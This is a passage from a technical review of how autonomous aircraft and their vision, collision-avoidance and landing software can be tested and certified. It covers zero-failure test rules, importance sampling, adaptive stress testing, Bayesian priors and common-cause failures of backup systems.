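Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent steering towards a target and on a toy problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. In ten altered versions of the first task, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence that the model was applicable was zero in all ten. In four unaltered versions, that confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. The test was easy because they left out the smaller alterations, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model.

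The published confidence figures are also medians over all the states, so up to half the states could fit the model less well. The median could hide a poor fit at the edge of a taxiway, for example. In one comparison, halving the width of the grid squares raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, so a low figure may reflect a coarse model instead of an unsafe system.

The method does not solve the problem of lasting errors, because it still resamples the environment at each step. The worst-case search covers a lasting condition whose error rates stay within the intervals. But an interval a few percentage points wide, computed from a mix of bright and dark images, contains neither the 91 per cent accuracy in bright light nor the 54 per cent in the dark. The tester still has to know that lighting matters and collect data for each lighting condition.

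*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that produces observations from the aircraft's state and a set of hidden variables, which can represent differences in appearance. The method divides the starting states into cells, searches each for failures by simulation, and computes limits on where the system could go next for any permitted values of the hidden variables. Because the limits allow for every permitted value at every step, they also cover a bad value that persists. The guarantee applies to the learned model, so it covers the real camera only if the model can produce every observation the camera might.

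### Finding the range that meets a target

Early in a project, the designer may not know the error rates at all. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving such probabilities in the model as unknowns and asking which values would let the mission meet its target. An unknown can stand for a design choice, such as the error rate of a camera system, or for a property of the place, such as how often buildings block a radio signal. The models are Markov decision processes, which extend Markov chains by including the choices available to the aircraft.

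In their example, a delivery drone must land where it is if it loses its radio link, and the danger is that it lands on a delivery robot. A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Let the route have 20 segments, let p be the chance of losing the link on each, and let q be the chance that the robot is underneath when the drone comes down. Then

P(landing on the robot) = q × [1 − (1 − p)²⁰].

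If q is 1 in 50 and the target is at most 1 such landing in 1,000 missions, p must be no more than about 0.0026. That limit allows a suburb where p is 0.001 but not a city where p is 0.005. To make the city qualify, the designer could change the route instead of the radio. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest having the drone land on designated roofs, away from the robot. If that reduced q to 1 in 200, the limit on p would rise to about 0.011, and the city would qualify.

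Given the range, testers can check specifically whether p is really below the limit in this city. Bakirtzis and colleagues want certification to work this way, with a list of permitted uses and places that grows or shrinks with the evidence. They compare it to the staged approval of medicines. Testing starts in the laboratory, moves to hardware-in-the-loop simulation and controlled sites, and ends with closely monitored operation, returning to an earlier stage when results require it. The calculation can still mislead if the formula is wrong. For example, in the simplified version, q would be higher than the designer assumed in a city where the link tends to fail where the robot works.

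### A helicopter that chose its own landing sites

Choosing where to land takes more judgement than following a line while taxiing. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) examines test flights of a UH-1 helicopter that picked its own landing spots on unprepared ground. Aurora Flight Sciences built the software, which mapped the ground with lidar, as a technology demonstration for the US Office of Naval Research. A qualified pilot was aboard every flight, ready to take over. The aim was to determine whether the Navy's existing test process could clear the software to make such landings on its own.

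The tests used the checklist that military helicopter pilots follow, which covers the landing zone's size, slope, wind and elevation, as well as an escape route and the power available. They did not evaluate elevation or power.

The first six flights took place at Quantico, Virginia, between December 2017 and January 2018, under conditions the test team controlled. The team put equipment cases in the landing area as obstacles and drove a golf cart into it as the helicopter approached. To pass, the software had to make at least 25 landings without a safety problem. It made 33, and it broke off its approach when the cart appeared. The software's main defect was that it stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable spot. On one flight it chose a place too close to a road and another too close to people, and the pilot moved the landing.

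The next 15 flights were at Twentynine Palms, California, in April and May 2018, during an exercise where Marines chose the sites. Nobody had cleared the desert brush. On the first flight, the software accepted only two of four sites, although the pilot thought the helicopter could have landed at one of the rejected sites. Later, Marines laid out sandbags to mark where they wanted the helicopter, but the software treated the sandbags as obstacles and picked another spot. On a flight carrying water, the software could not find an acceptable place among the bushes. The pilot took over both times.

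Some of this was due to wide safety margins. The software treated anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle, including tumbleweed that the rotor would have blown away, and it accepted slopes of only up to 3°, although the helicopter could handle 6°. It did better than expected in dust and completed a landing in what the pilot considered a full "brownout", when dust hides the ground. The researchers counted 46 landings in California, although the flight-by-flight figures add up to 47.

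Costello and colleagues concluded that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe, but that the software was unsuitable for the mission. The senior officers they consulted, who certify human pilots, all agreed.

### Scoring the outcome or the decision

These landings look excellent by the standards of the coverage calculation. The software succeeded every time if the index is "lands without a safety problem", but the sandbag and water flights were failures if it is "delivers the supplies where the Marines asked". A tester can't estimate the probability of delivering as asked from the number of landings, because that number leaves out the attempts that the software declined or the pilot took over. The tester would have to record every landing request and its outcome.

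Even the first probability is uncertain. After 79 landings without a safety problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure comes from counting the landings at Quantico and in the desert as one condition.

The alternative is to score each decision against accepted practice, as an examiner does. In California, the safety pilot recorded whether he agreed with the size, slope, obstacles and position of each landing site. This gives information from every decision, including those where luck prevented an accident, so it suits expensive flights. But one pilot made all the judgements, and the score sheet shows full agreement for the first flight even though he disagreed with the software's rejection of a site. The sheet seems to have missed rejections, which were the main problem.

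Accepted practice may also be the wrong standard. Software that rejects a cluttered site may be safer than a pilot who accepts it, and software with better sensors might reasonably land where a pilot would not. Perez and colleagues score outcomes partly so that different designs can pass. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good, because an aircraft that continues into worsening weather may still arrive safely 19 times out of 20.

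An accurate simulator lets a tester judge a decision separately from the luck in its outcome. The tester can stop a run at the moment of decision and replay it under hundreds of combinations of gusts and traffic, trying each option once in each combination. If turning back succeeds in 99 per cent of the replays and continuing succeeds in 95 per cent, continuing was the worse decision even if the original run ended well. If the best option succeeds in only 10 per cent of replays, software that chooses it has made the best decision available.

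### When the simulator is wrong

More runs do not correct an error in the simulator. If 98 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs succeed, the statistical uncertainty is only about 0.3 percentage points. But if the simulator's turbulence is too gentle and the real success rate is 95 per cent, the estimate is wrong by 3 percentage points, about ten times the statistical uncertainty, and the real failure rate is two and a half times what the tester reported.

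Real flights can reveal the error, but reliably telling a 95 per cent success rate from 98 per cent by counting successes would take more than 200 flights in a single condition. It is more efficient to fly fewer missions, repeat each in the simulator with the same wind and commands, and compare the recorded positions and sensor readings moment by moment. The model test that Peper and colleagues propose could serve a similar purpose, with the simulator as the original environment and the real world as the new one. They note that whether photorealistic scenes built by neural networks represent reality soundly enough for such guarantees remains an open question.

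Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes some of these errors because the flight computer and its timing are real, but other errors remain because the camera images, lidar returns and air are still simulated. A simulation of Quantico could have reproduced the equipment cases and the golf cart perfectly without providing any information about tumbleweed.

Sensors also get worse with use or damage, which a simulator that assumes fully working sensors leaves out. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, the thesis behind the helicopter study, simulates sensor errors for a different task, locating an object with radar and an infrared sensor. An equation fitted to 729 simulated combinations of errors in direction, elevation and range predicts the resulting position error at 10 and 20 nautical miles. A designer could use such an equation to set the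 point at which the aircraft's information about its surroundings is too poor to support a decision. The equation predicts only position error, so someone would still have to establish how much error each decision can tolerate.

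## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A good aircraft may not fail at all in testing, however accurate the simulator. If 100 runs produce no failures, the aircraft might fail once in 200 missions or once in 200 million. A tester can calculate which failure rates are implausible after a given number of runs without failure, but showing this way that an aircraft meets the rates required of airliners would take an enormous number of runs.

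### The zero-failure rule

If an aircraft fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs so many clean trials that an aircraft with failure probability p would get through them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

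The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Likewise, for a limit of λ failures per hour, the tester needs about 3/λ failure-free hours. The table applies this to the limits for each severity of failure condition. Its last column uses Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

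| Severity | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | One aircraft flying non-stop | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required test hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the manufacturer then fixes the software, the earlier hours come from a different program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

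The test also often rejects aircraft that meet the requirement. An aircraft with a failure rate exactly at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of that rate still has a 26 per cent chance of being rejected. An applicant who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs an aircraft with a failure rate far below the limit.

### What 100 clean runs show

In the coverage calculation, which starts from a uniform prior, 100 clean runs give a probability of 101/102, or 0.990, that the next mission succeeds. Operators care about more than one mission, though. After N clean runs, the posterior distribution for the true success probability θ is (N + 1)θᴺ. The chance of M further successes in a row would be θᴹ if θ were known, so the tester averages θᴹ over that distribution:

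P(next M missions all succeed) = ∫ θᴹ (N + 1)θᴺ dθ = (N + 1)/(N + M + 1).

This is a special case of the prediction formula from Perez and colleagues. After 100 clean runs, the probability of no failures is 0.91 for the next 10 missions, 0.50 for the next 100 and 0.09 for the next 1,000. Raising 0.990 to the 100th power would give 0.37 for the next 100 missions, which is too low because all the missions share the same unknown θ. A 99 per cent chance of 1,000 clean missions would require about 99,000 clean runs.

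The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the runs. In the surf-monitoring example, 100 clean runs in each of the 15 conditions would give an overall estimate of 0.990. If the tester had instead drawn the conditions in their real proportions and pooled all 1,500 runs, the estimate would be 1501/1502, or 0.9993. The first estimate is lower because each condition has its own uniform prior, which adds 15 imaginary failures in total, while pooling adds only one.

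The 2012 paper's error formula approximates the posterior by a bell curve around its peak. When there are no failures, the posterior has no rounded peak and is still rising when it reaches θ = 1, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. The zero-failure rule instead gives a sensible upper limit on the failure probability, which is 3 per cent after 100 runs without a failure.

Safety depends on the error relative to the failure probability, and for a given number of runs this relative error grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a failure probability p to within about 10 per cent of its value (one standard deviation) takes roughly 100/p runs. That is 200 runs or fewer for a system that fails half the time, and 10 million for one that fails once in 100,000 missions. Perez and colleagues also conclude from their formula that a system of middling performance needs more data than a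 very good one, but this is true only of the absolute error.

### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 examined whether a practical amount of testing could show that software meets limits like 10⁻⁹. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a failure probability per input, because the situations that trigger a program's errors arise at random. If a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second and may fail on no more than one ten-hour mission in a billion, it can fail on only about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. Testing such a program until it failed once would take about 1.1 million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000.

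Software improves during testing because engineers fix the bugs they find, and reliability growth models use this trend to predict the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

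Butler and Finelli also considered running tests faster than real time, which can work for slow systems. If a program receives one input an hour in service and a tester can supply one every tenth of a second, the test takes 32 years instead of over a million. But a flight-control program already receives ten or more inputs a second, and they expected such programs to use most of their computer's capacity, leaving little room to speed up the tests.

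Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer started with no useful beliefs about it, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This is the coverage prediction above, in hours instead of missions. The program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so predicting a further billion hours with even odds requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who starts with more optimistic beliefs needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that there is an even chance of a million more, the observer must essentially have believed that figure beforehand.

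They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. One source is a manufacturer's record. If eight earlier products from the same development method all met the requirement, the rule of succession gives a probability of 0.9 that the next one will too, assuming the products are comparable. Mathematical proof can also provide evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they thought it didn't help enough to reach such extreme levels.

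Software may be this reliable, but according to both papers, nobody could know it until the software had been in service for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety-critical software can never be credited with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, which a tester could demonstrate with about 30,000 failure-free demands. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 likewise accepts that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

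The argument that simulation would take too much computing time has weakened since 1993. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight 100 times faster than real time, they would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. But the flight software would have to run on ordinary computers, since the real flight computer can't be sped up. The simulator would also have to accurately model events that happen once in a billion hours, and no fleet has flown enough to check whether it does.

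### Importance sampling

Most simulated flights are uneventful and reveal little about rare failures. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, give the standard formula:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ).

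Here xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of those conditions is p(xᵢ) in real operation and q(xᵢ) in the test. Each run is weighted by the ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), so if the conditions are 1,000 times more common in the test than in real operation, a failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

As an illustration, let severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 10,000, and let the aircraft fail in a tenth of them and never otherwise. The true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 ordinary runs there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A tester who instead puts severe gusts in half of 1,000 runs can expect about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

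50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁵,

with a standard error of about 14 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs for the same precision.

The method can also mislead if the aircraft has a second fault that the tester doesn't know about. If that fault causes a failure on 1 ordinary flight in 20,000, the true failure probability rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The test includes only 500 ordinary flights, so there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the fault never shows up. The estimate then stays at about 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true value, with the same reassuring standard error. If the fault does appear once, that run has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, more than 30 times too high.

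Much recent work tries to choose q automatically. The ideal q samples only failures, each in proportion to how likely it is in service, but a tester would have to know all the failures already to construct it. The cross-entropy method approaches this ideal in stages, moving the sampling towards increasingly rare events. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimate becomes less stable when failures occur in several separate regions, as in the example with two faults. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions to cover several regions, and accurately estimates probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in its numerical examples. Even the lowest of these probabilities is 10,000 times the airliner limit. When the simulator is too slow for this method,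 *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast statistical approximation of the simulator to decide where to sample.

A regulator would also want a limit on the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees a given accuracy, with a given confidence, from a finite number of samples. It also discusses general tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error using only the number of runs and the largest amount that one run could contribute. In the gust example, a failure on an ordinary flight would have a weight of 2, so after 1,000 runs the inequality can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 0.08. If the tester could prove that ordinary flights never fail, the largest weight would be 0.0002 and the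 limit would fall to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, a far greater improvement than a few thousand extra runs would give.

All these methods take p, the frequency of each condition in service, as given. If severe gusts are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true failure probability in the first example is ten times the estimate, however many runs the tester makes.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning program controls the simulator's random events, such as other pilots' manoeuvres. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty when the aircraft miss each other, which is larger for wider misses. A further penalty for using improbable events steers the search towards plausible accidents.

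*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of the collision avoidance system ACAS X, without access to its code. The study took 100 starting situations for two aircraft from an encounter model and simulated 2,000 variations of each. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 situations. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100. Some of the three-aircraft collisions involved a design flaw, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to hold the same climb rate. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on a fix.

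The 18 per cent is the share of starting situations in which a search for failures could find a sequence of events leading to a near collision, not the probability of one. In ordinary simulations of a later version, with nearly 6 million encounters, that probability was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousandth as high. Lee and colleagues also give a likelihood for each accident they found, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but these are probability densities. Testers can use them to rank accidents within one model, but to get a probability of failure they would have to add up all the other ways of failing, including countless slight variations of the same accident.

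In 82 situations the search found no near collision, which could mean either that none was possible or that the search missed one. The results also depend on the simulator, in which sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay of a few seconds. The simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots more careful, so Lee and colleagues thought some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced were even rarer in reality than in their model.

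The method can also compare two systems by searching for situations in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor TCAS, and found them in 10. They searched the same number for the reverse and found it in 22. A manufacturer could use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

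*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such searches work on commercial software. It adds errors to the position that an autonomous truck's driving software perceives for a car cutting in front of the truck.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 2,000 | 0 |
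| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model, the type used to generate images, on the most dangerous error patterns found so far and uses it to produce new ones. Both searches also needed 1,000 training runs, and Warner and colleagues spent several thousand more tuning the stress test, so the comparison with 2,000 ordinary runs makes the searches look more efficient than they were. Even so, the searches found collisions that ordinary sampling had missed.

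The 2,000 runs without a collision suggest, by the zero-failure rule, that the collision probability in this scenario is below about 0.15 per cent. The search results of 94.6 and 3.1 per cent are far higher, but they do not estimate this probability because both methods chose errors to cause collisions. The stress test also tended to find variations of one kind of accident, a problem known as mode collapse. The diffusion method found more varied and more likely accidents. Warner and colleagues classed four of its nine collisions as physically unavoidable and five as failures of the driving software.

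They simulated the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them, using a bell curve that widens with distance. The curve was meant to represent the worst performance the specification allows, so they argued that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This doesn't quite follow, because their model draws a new error at each moment, and a smaller error that persists for several seconds could be more dangerous than a larger one that keeps changing.

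### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues use one set of runs to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall failure probability. Their method fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the runs so far and uses it to predict whether the system will fail in untested conditions. Each round adds three runs: one where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one where the surrogate predicts likely failures. After the last round, the tester evaluates the surrogate at a very large number of points and weights each predicted failure by how likely those conditions are in service.

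The method was applied to a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft approaches to land. A flight simulator generated the images, and a failure meant the network missed the runway. Only the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles) and the angle of the approach (1° to 7°) varied. In the model of normal operations, the angle followed a bell curve centred on 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°.

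Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, giving a standard error of about 40 per cent.

Nobody knows the true failure probability of the runway detector, so Moss and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, its errors were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent of the true value. With the same surrogate but simpler ways of choosing the runs, the errors were 26 to 58 per cent on the first problem, 17 to 27 per cent on the second and 0.3 to 10 per cent on the third. Exploration was essential in a shorter test with 90 runs and two separate failure regions. Choosing only points near the predicted boundary gave an error of 94 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent when all three kinds of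 run were used.

The errors were small for problems with only two inputs and large, distinct failure regions. The surrogate could miss a small pocket of failures between the tested points, and adding inputs such as weather, time of day and different airports makes such pockets easier to miss. Moss and colleagues expect the method to extend to more inputs, but the runway experiment did not test this.

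The estimate is also very sensitive to the model of normal operations. A hypothetical detector that fails whenever the approach angle is more than 1.4° from 3° would fail on about 0.5 per cent of images if the angle's standard deviation were 0.5°, and on about 2 per cent if it were 0.6°. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from flight data and checking the simulator against real flights.

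The 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a probability per image, so it can't be compared directly with a limit per flight hour. At the time, developers were using the method alongside the usual software standard, DO-178C, to support FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### What a prior belief can add

Engineers usually know something about software before they test it. They may have strong reasons to think a simple program is correct, but no idea how often it would fail if it were not. To use ordinary Bayesian inference, they would have to assign probabilities across all possible failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them specify only the beliefs they can justify, then calculate the result using the least favorable prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

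Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered experts who make a claim about software but are not certain of it. For example, an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a program fails on less than 1 flight in 10,000, and can say nothing about the remaining 1 per cent. In the worst case, the program fails on every flight if the claim is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next flight could be just over 1 per cent. The 1 per cent doubt contributes about 100 times as much to that probability as the claimed failure rate does. A single flight without failure would rule out that worst case, so even a short test can help.

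Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this to autonomous vehicles. Let P be the prior probability that the design has no faults that could cause an accident. If it does have one, let x be the chance that the fault stays hidden through the whole test. After a clean test, the probability of a further clean period k times as long is

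[P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The value of x is unknown, so the tester uses the one that gives the lowest probability of clean future flights. This worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a very rare fault would probably stay hidden in future too, and the test would probably have revealed a very common one. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst case is a fault with a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden during the test. After 1,000 clean flights, the probability that the next 5,000 are also clean is then at least 0.94, compared with 0.17 under the uniform prior.

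The table shows how strong the prior belief has to be for 95 per cent confidence.

| Length of future clean period, relative to the test | Prior probability of no faults needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 0.50 |
| 0.5 times | 0.72 |
| The same | 0.82 |
| 5 times | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 0.93 |
| 100 times | 0.95 |

The test contributes a lot to confidence about a short future period. After 1,000 flights without a failure, an engineer who gave even odds that the software has no faults can be 95 per cent confident that the next 200 flights will also be free of failures. To be as confident about a period 100 times the length of the test, the engineer has to be about 95 per cent sure beforehand that the software has no faults, and the test adds almost nothing. This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 findings. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether a trial can continue for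 another few months than to approving a fleet for its whole life.

The result is only as reliable as the prior. A manufacturer relying on its record alone could justify a prior of 0.9 only if it knew that eight comparable products were all free of faults. Confident engineers have also been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

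A belief in perfection is also implausible for much machine-learning software. A runway detector that misses the runway in 0.6 per cent of images clearly has faults. For self-driving cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues instead use a belief in a low accident rate. In their example, a developer is 80 per cent confident that a car causes no more than one accident in 100 million km, and wants 90 per cent confidence that a trial will have none. After driving any distance without an accident, the developer can then justify driving about three times that distance in another trial. This approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres, over which even a car that averages one accident in 100 million km would have only a 1 per cent chance of an accident.

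Showing that a long-run failure rate is low takes a lot of testing, even when the developer already strongly believes the system is safe. American drivers average about one death per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing that an autonomous car is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues report that this falls to 69 million miles if the developer is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average American driver.

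## Shared causes of failure, and the value of backup systems

Multiplying small probabilities quickly gives a number far too small for any test to confirm. If two flight computers each fail on 1 mission in 10,000, and neither failure makes the other more likely, both will fail on only 1 mission in 100 million. But a single lightning strike or software error could stop both at once. Perez and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the probability of the weather by the probability of a fault, as if the two were independent.

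### Weather that causes faults

Ice can jam a control surface and also reduce the wing's lift. On a hot day electronics may overheat, and the thinner air leaves less thrust to spare. Gusts make servos work harder while pushing the aircraft off its path. In each case a fault becomes more likely just when the aircraft is least able to cope with it. To allow for this, the tester needs the joint probability of each weather condition and fault:

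P(Sᵢ | D, I) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(Sᵢ | Wⱼ, Fₖ, D) × P(Wⱼ, Fₖ | I),

where P(Wⱼ, Fₖ | I) = P(Wⱼ | I) × P(Fₖ | Wⱼ, I).

The last factor is the probability of the fault in that particular weather, instead of an average over all weather.

Suppose a drone meets strong gusts on 10 per cent of its missions and loses a servo on 1 mission in 1,000. If it loses a servo, it crashes 1 time in 100 in calm air and half the time in those gusts.

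| Servo failures | Probability in calm air | Probability in gusts | Resulting crashes per million missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to gusts | 0.001 | 0.001 | 59 |
| Ten times as likely in gusts | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 268 |
| Only in gusts | 0 | 0.01 | 500 |

The weather and the average failure rate are the same in every row, so an applicant who knows only these can't tell which row applies. A cautious applicant could use the last row, which is the worst possible case, until better data arrive. Collecting those data would require recording the weather at every failure, and a small fleet has few failures to sort by weather.

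Dependence between failures and weather matters less where weather alone accounts for most of the risk. If servo failures in the surf-monitoring example were twice as likely in 20-knot winds as in lighter ones, with the overall failure rate unchanged, the horizontal figure would fall only from 0.760 to 0.737.

A fault and bad weather can also be dangerous together when neither causes the other. In December 2023, a US Air Force F-16C lost its primary flight and navigation instruments in bad weather and crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. The same failure would probably have been much less serious in clear air, where a pilot can keep the wings level by looking at the horizon. The coverage probability already accounts for this combination, as long as the tester simulates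 that fault in that weather.

### One figure for six limits

The surf-monitoring example produced six measures of robust autonomy: 0.9737 for bank angle, 0.9737 for load factor, 0.9806 for angle of attack, 0.9820 for air speed, 0.7600 for horizontal position and 0.8208 for vertical position. These measures set bounds on how often the aircraft stays within all six limits on the same approach, but they don't determine the exact frequency.

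Multiplying them gives 0.57, which would be right if the indices failed independently. They probably don't, since a strong wind can push an aircraft off its path both sideways and vertically. The lowest possible value occurs if no approach ever breaks more than one limit, so that the failures add up:

1 − (0.0263 + 0.0263 + 0.0194 + 0.0180 + 0.2400 + 0.1792) = 0.49.

The highest is 0.76, which occurs if every approach that breaks any limit also breaks the horizontal one.

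Calculating the minimum separately for each combination of weather and fault, then averaging, narrows this range slightly by raising the minimum from 0.49 to at least 0.51. For example, with a failed servo in a 20-knot wind, horizontal coverage is 0.018 and vertical coverage is at most 0.718, so many of those approaches must break both limits.

The tester can avoid the problem by counting the runs in which all six indices stayed within limits. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 24 break the horizontal limit and 18 break the vertical one, including 15 that break both. Then 27 runs break at least one limit and 73 satisfy both, whereas multiplying the two separate success rates would predict 62. The tester puts the count of joint successes into the same (R + 1)/(N + 2) formula as before, with the same weights. Perez and colleagues recorded all six indices, so they could have calculated this without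 more simulations.

The strict position tolerances dominate the joint probability. For the first four indices, which concern the flight envelope, the joint probability lies between 0.91 and 0.97. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.913, a failure probability of 8.7 per cent, but the true failure probability could be as low as 2.6 per cent.

When any one failure is enough to spoil a mission, multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each failure gives too pessimistic an estimate if failures tend to coincide, because they then spoil fewer missions in total. For a part and its backup, multiplying their failure probabilities is too optimistic if their failures tend to coincide, because both fail together more often than the product implies.

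### Backups that fail together

Engineers often describe shared failures with a "beta factor", the fraction β of a part's failures that also disable its twin. If each part fails on a mission with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]².

If q is 10⁻⁴ and β is 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The pair's failure probability is therefore about 500 times the 10⁻⁸ that independence would give. A third identical part would help very little if whatever disables the first two also disables the third.

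Shared causes of failure include a common power supply, a bad production batch and a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both parts. The usual defence is to use different kinds of parts. Amazon's older delivery drone, for example, had both a laser and contact switches, and rain that disrupts the laser's readings is unlikely to press a switch as well.

The F-16 near Kunsan lost both its navigation system and that system's backup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*. One accident can't show whether such failures are related, but a fault tree with an AND gate would make this kind of event look almost impossible.

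Two copies of one program are no protection against a mistake in it. Two programs written by separate teams are better, but some situations are harder than others, and both teams may go wrong in the same ones. Suppose each program fails in 1 situation in 1,000, and all of these failures fall within the hardest 1 per cent of situations. Each program then fails in a tenth of the hard situations. Even if their failures are otherwise unrelated, both fail with probability

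0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying the averages gives. The teams may also have worked from the same faulty requirement.

Neural networks trained on similar data can also fail together. TaxiNet, the taxiing network, misread the aircraft's heading in about 9 per cent of bright images and 46 per cent of dark ones, or about 30 per cent overall. If a second network had the same error rates, and the two erred independently within each lighting condition, both would be wrong on 21 per cent of dark images and 12.5 per cent of all images. Squaring the overall error rate gives only 9 per cent, because it leaves out the effect of lighting. The true figure would be higher than 12.5 per cent if the two networks struggled with the same dark images, and if they made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not reveal it. Here too, the tester can run both on the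 same images and count how often they fail together.

### Monitors that hand over to a backup

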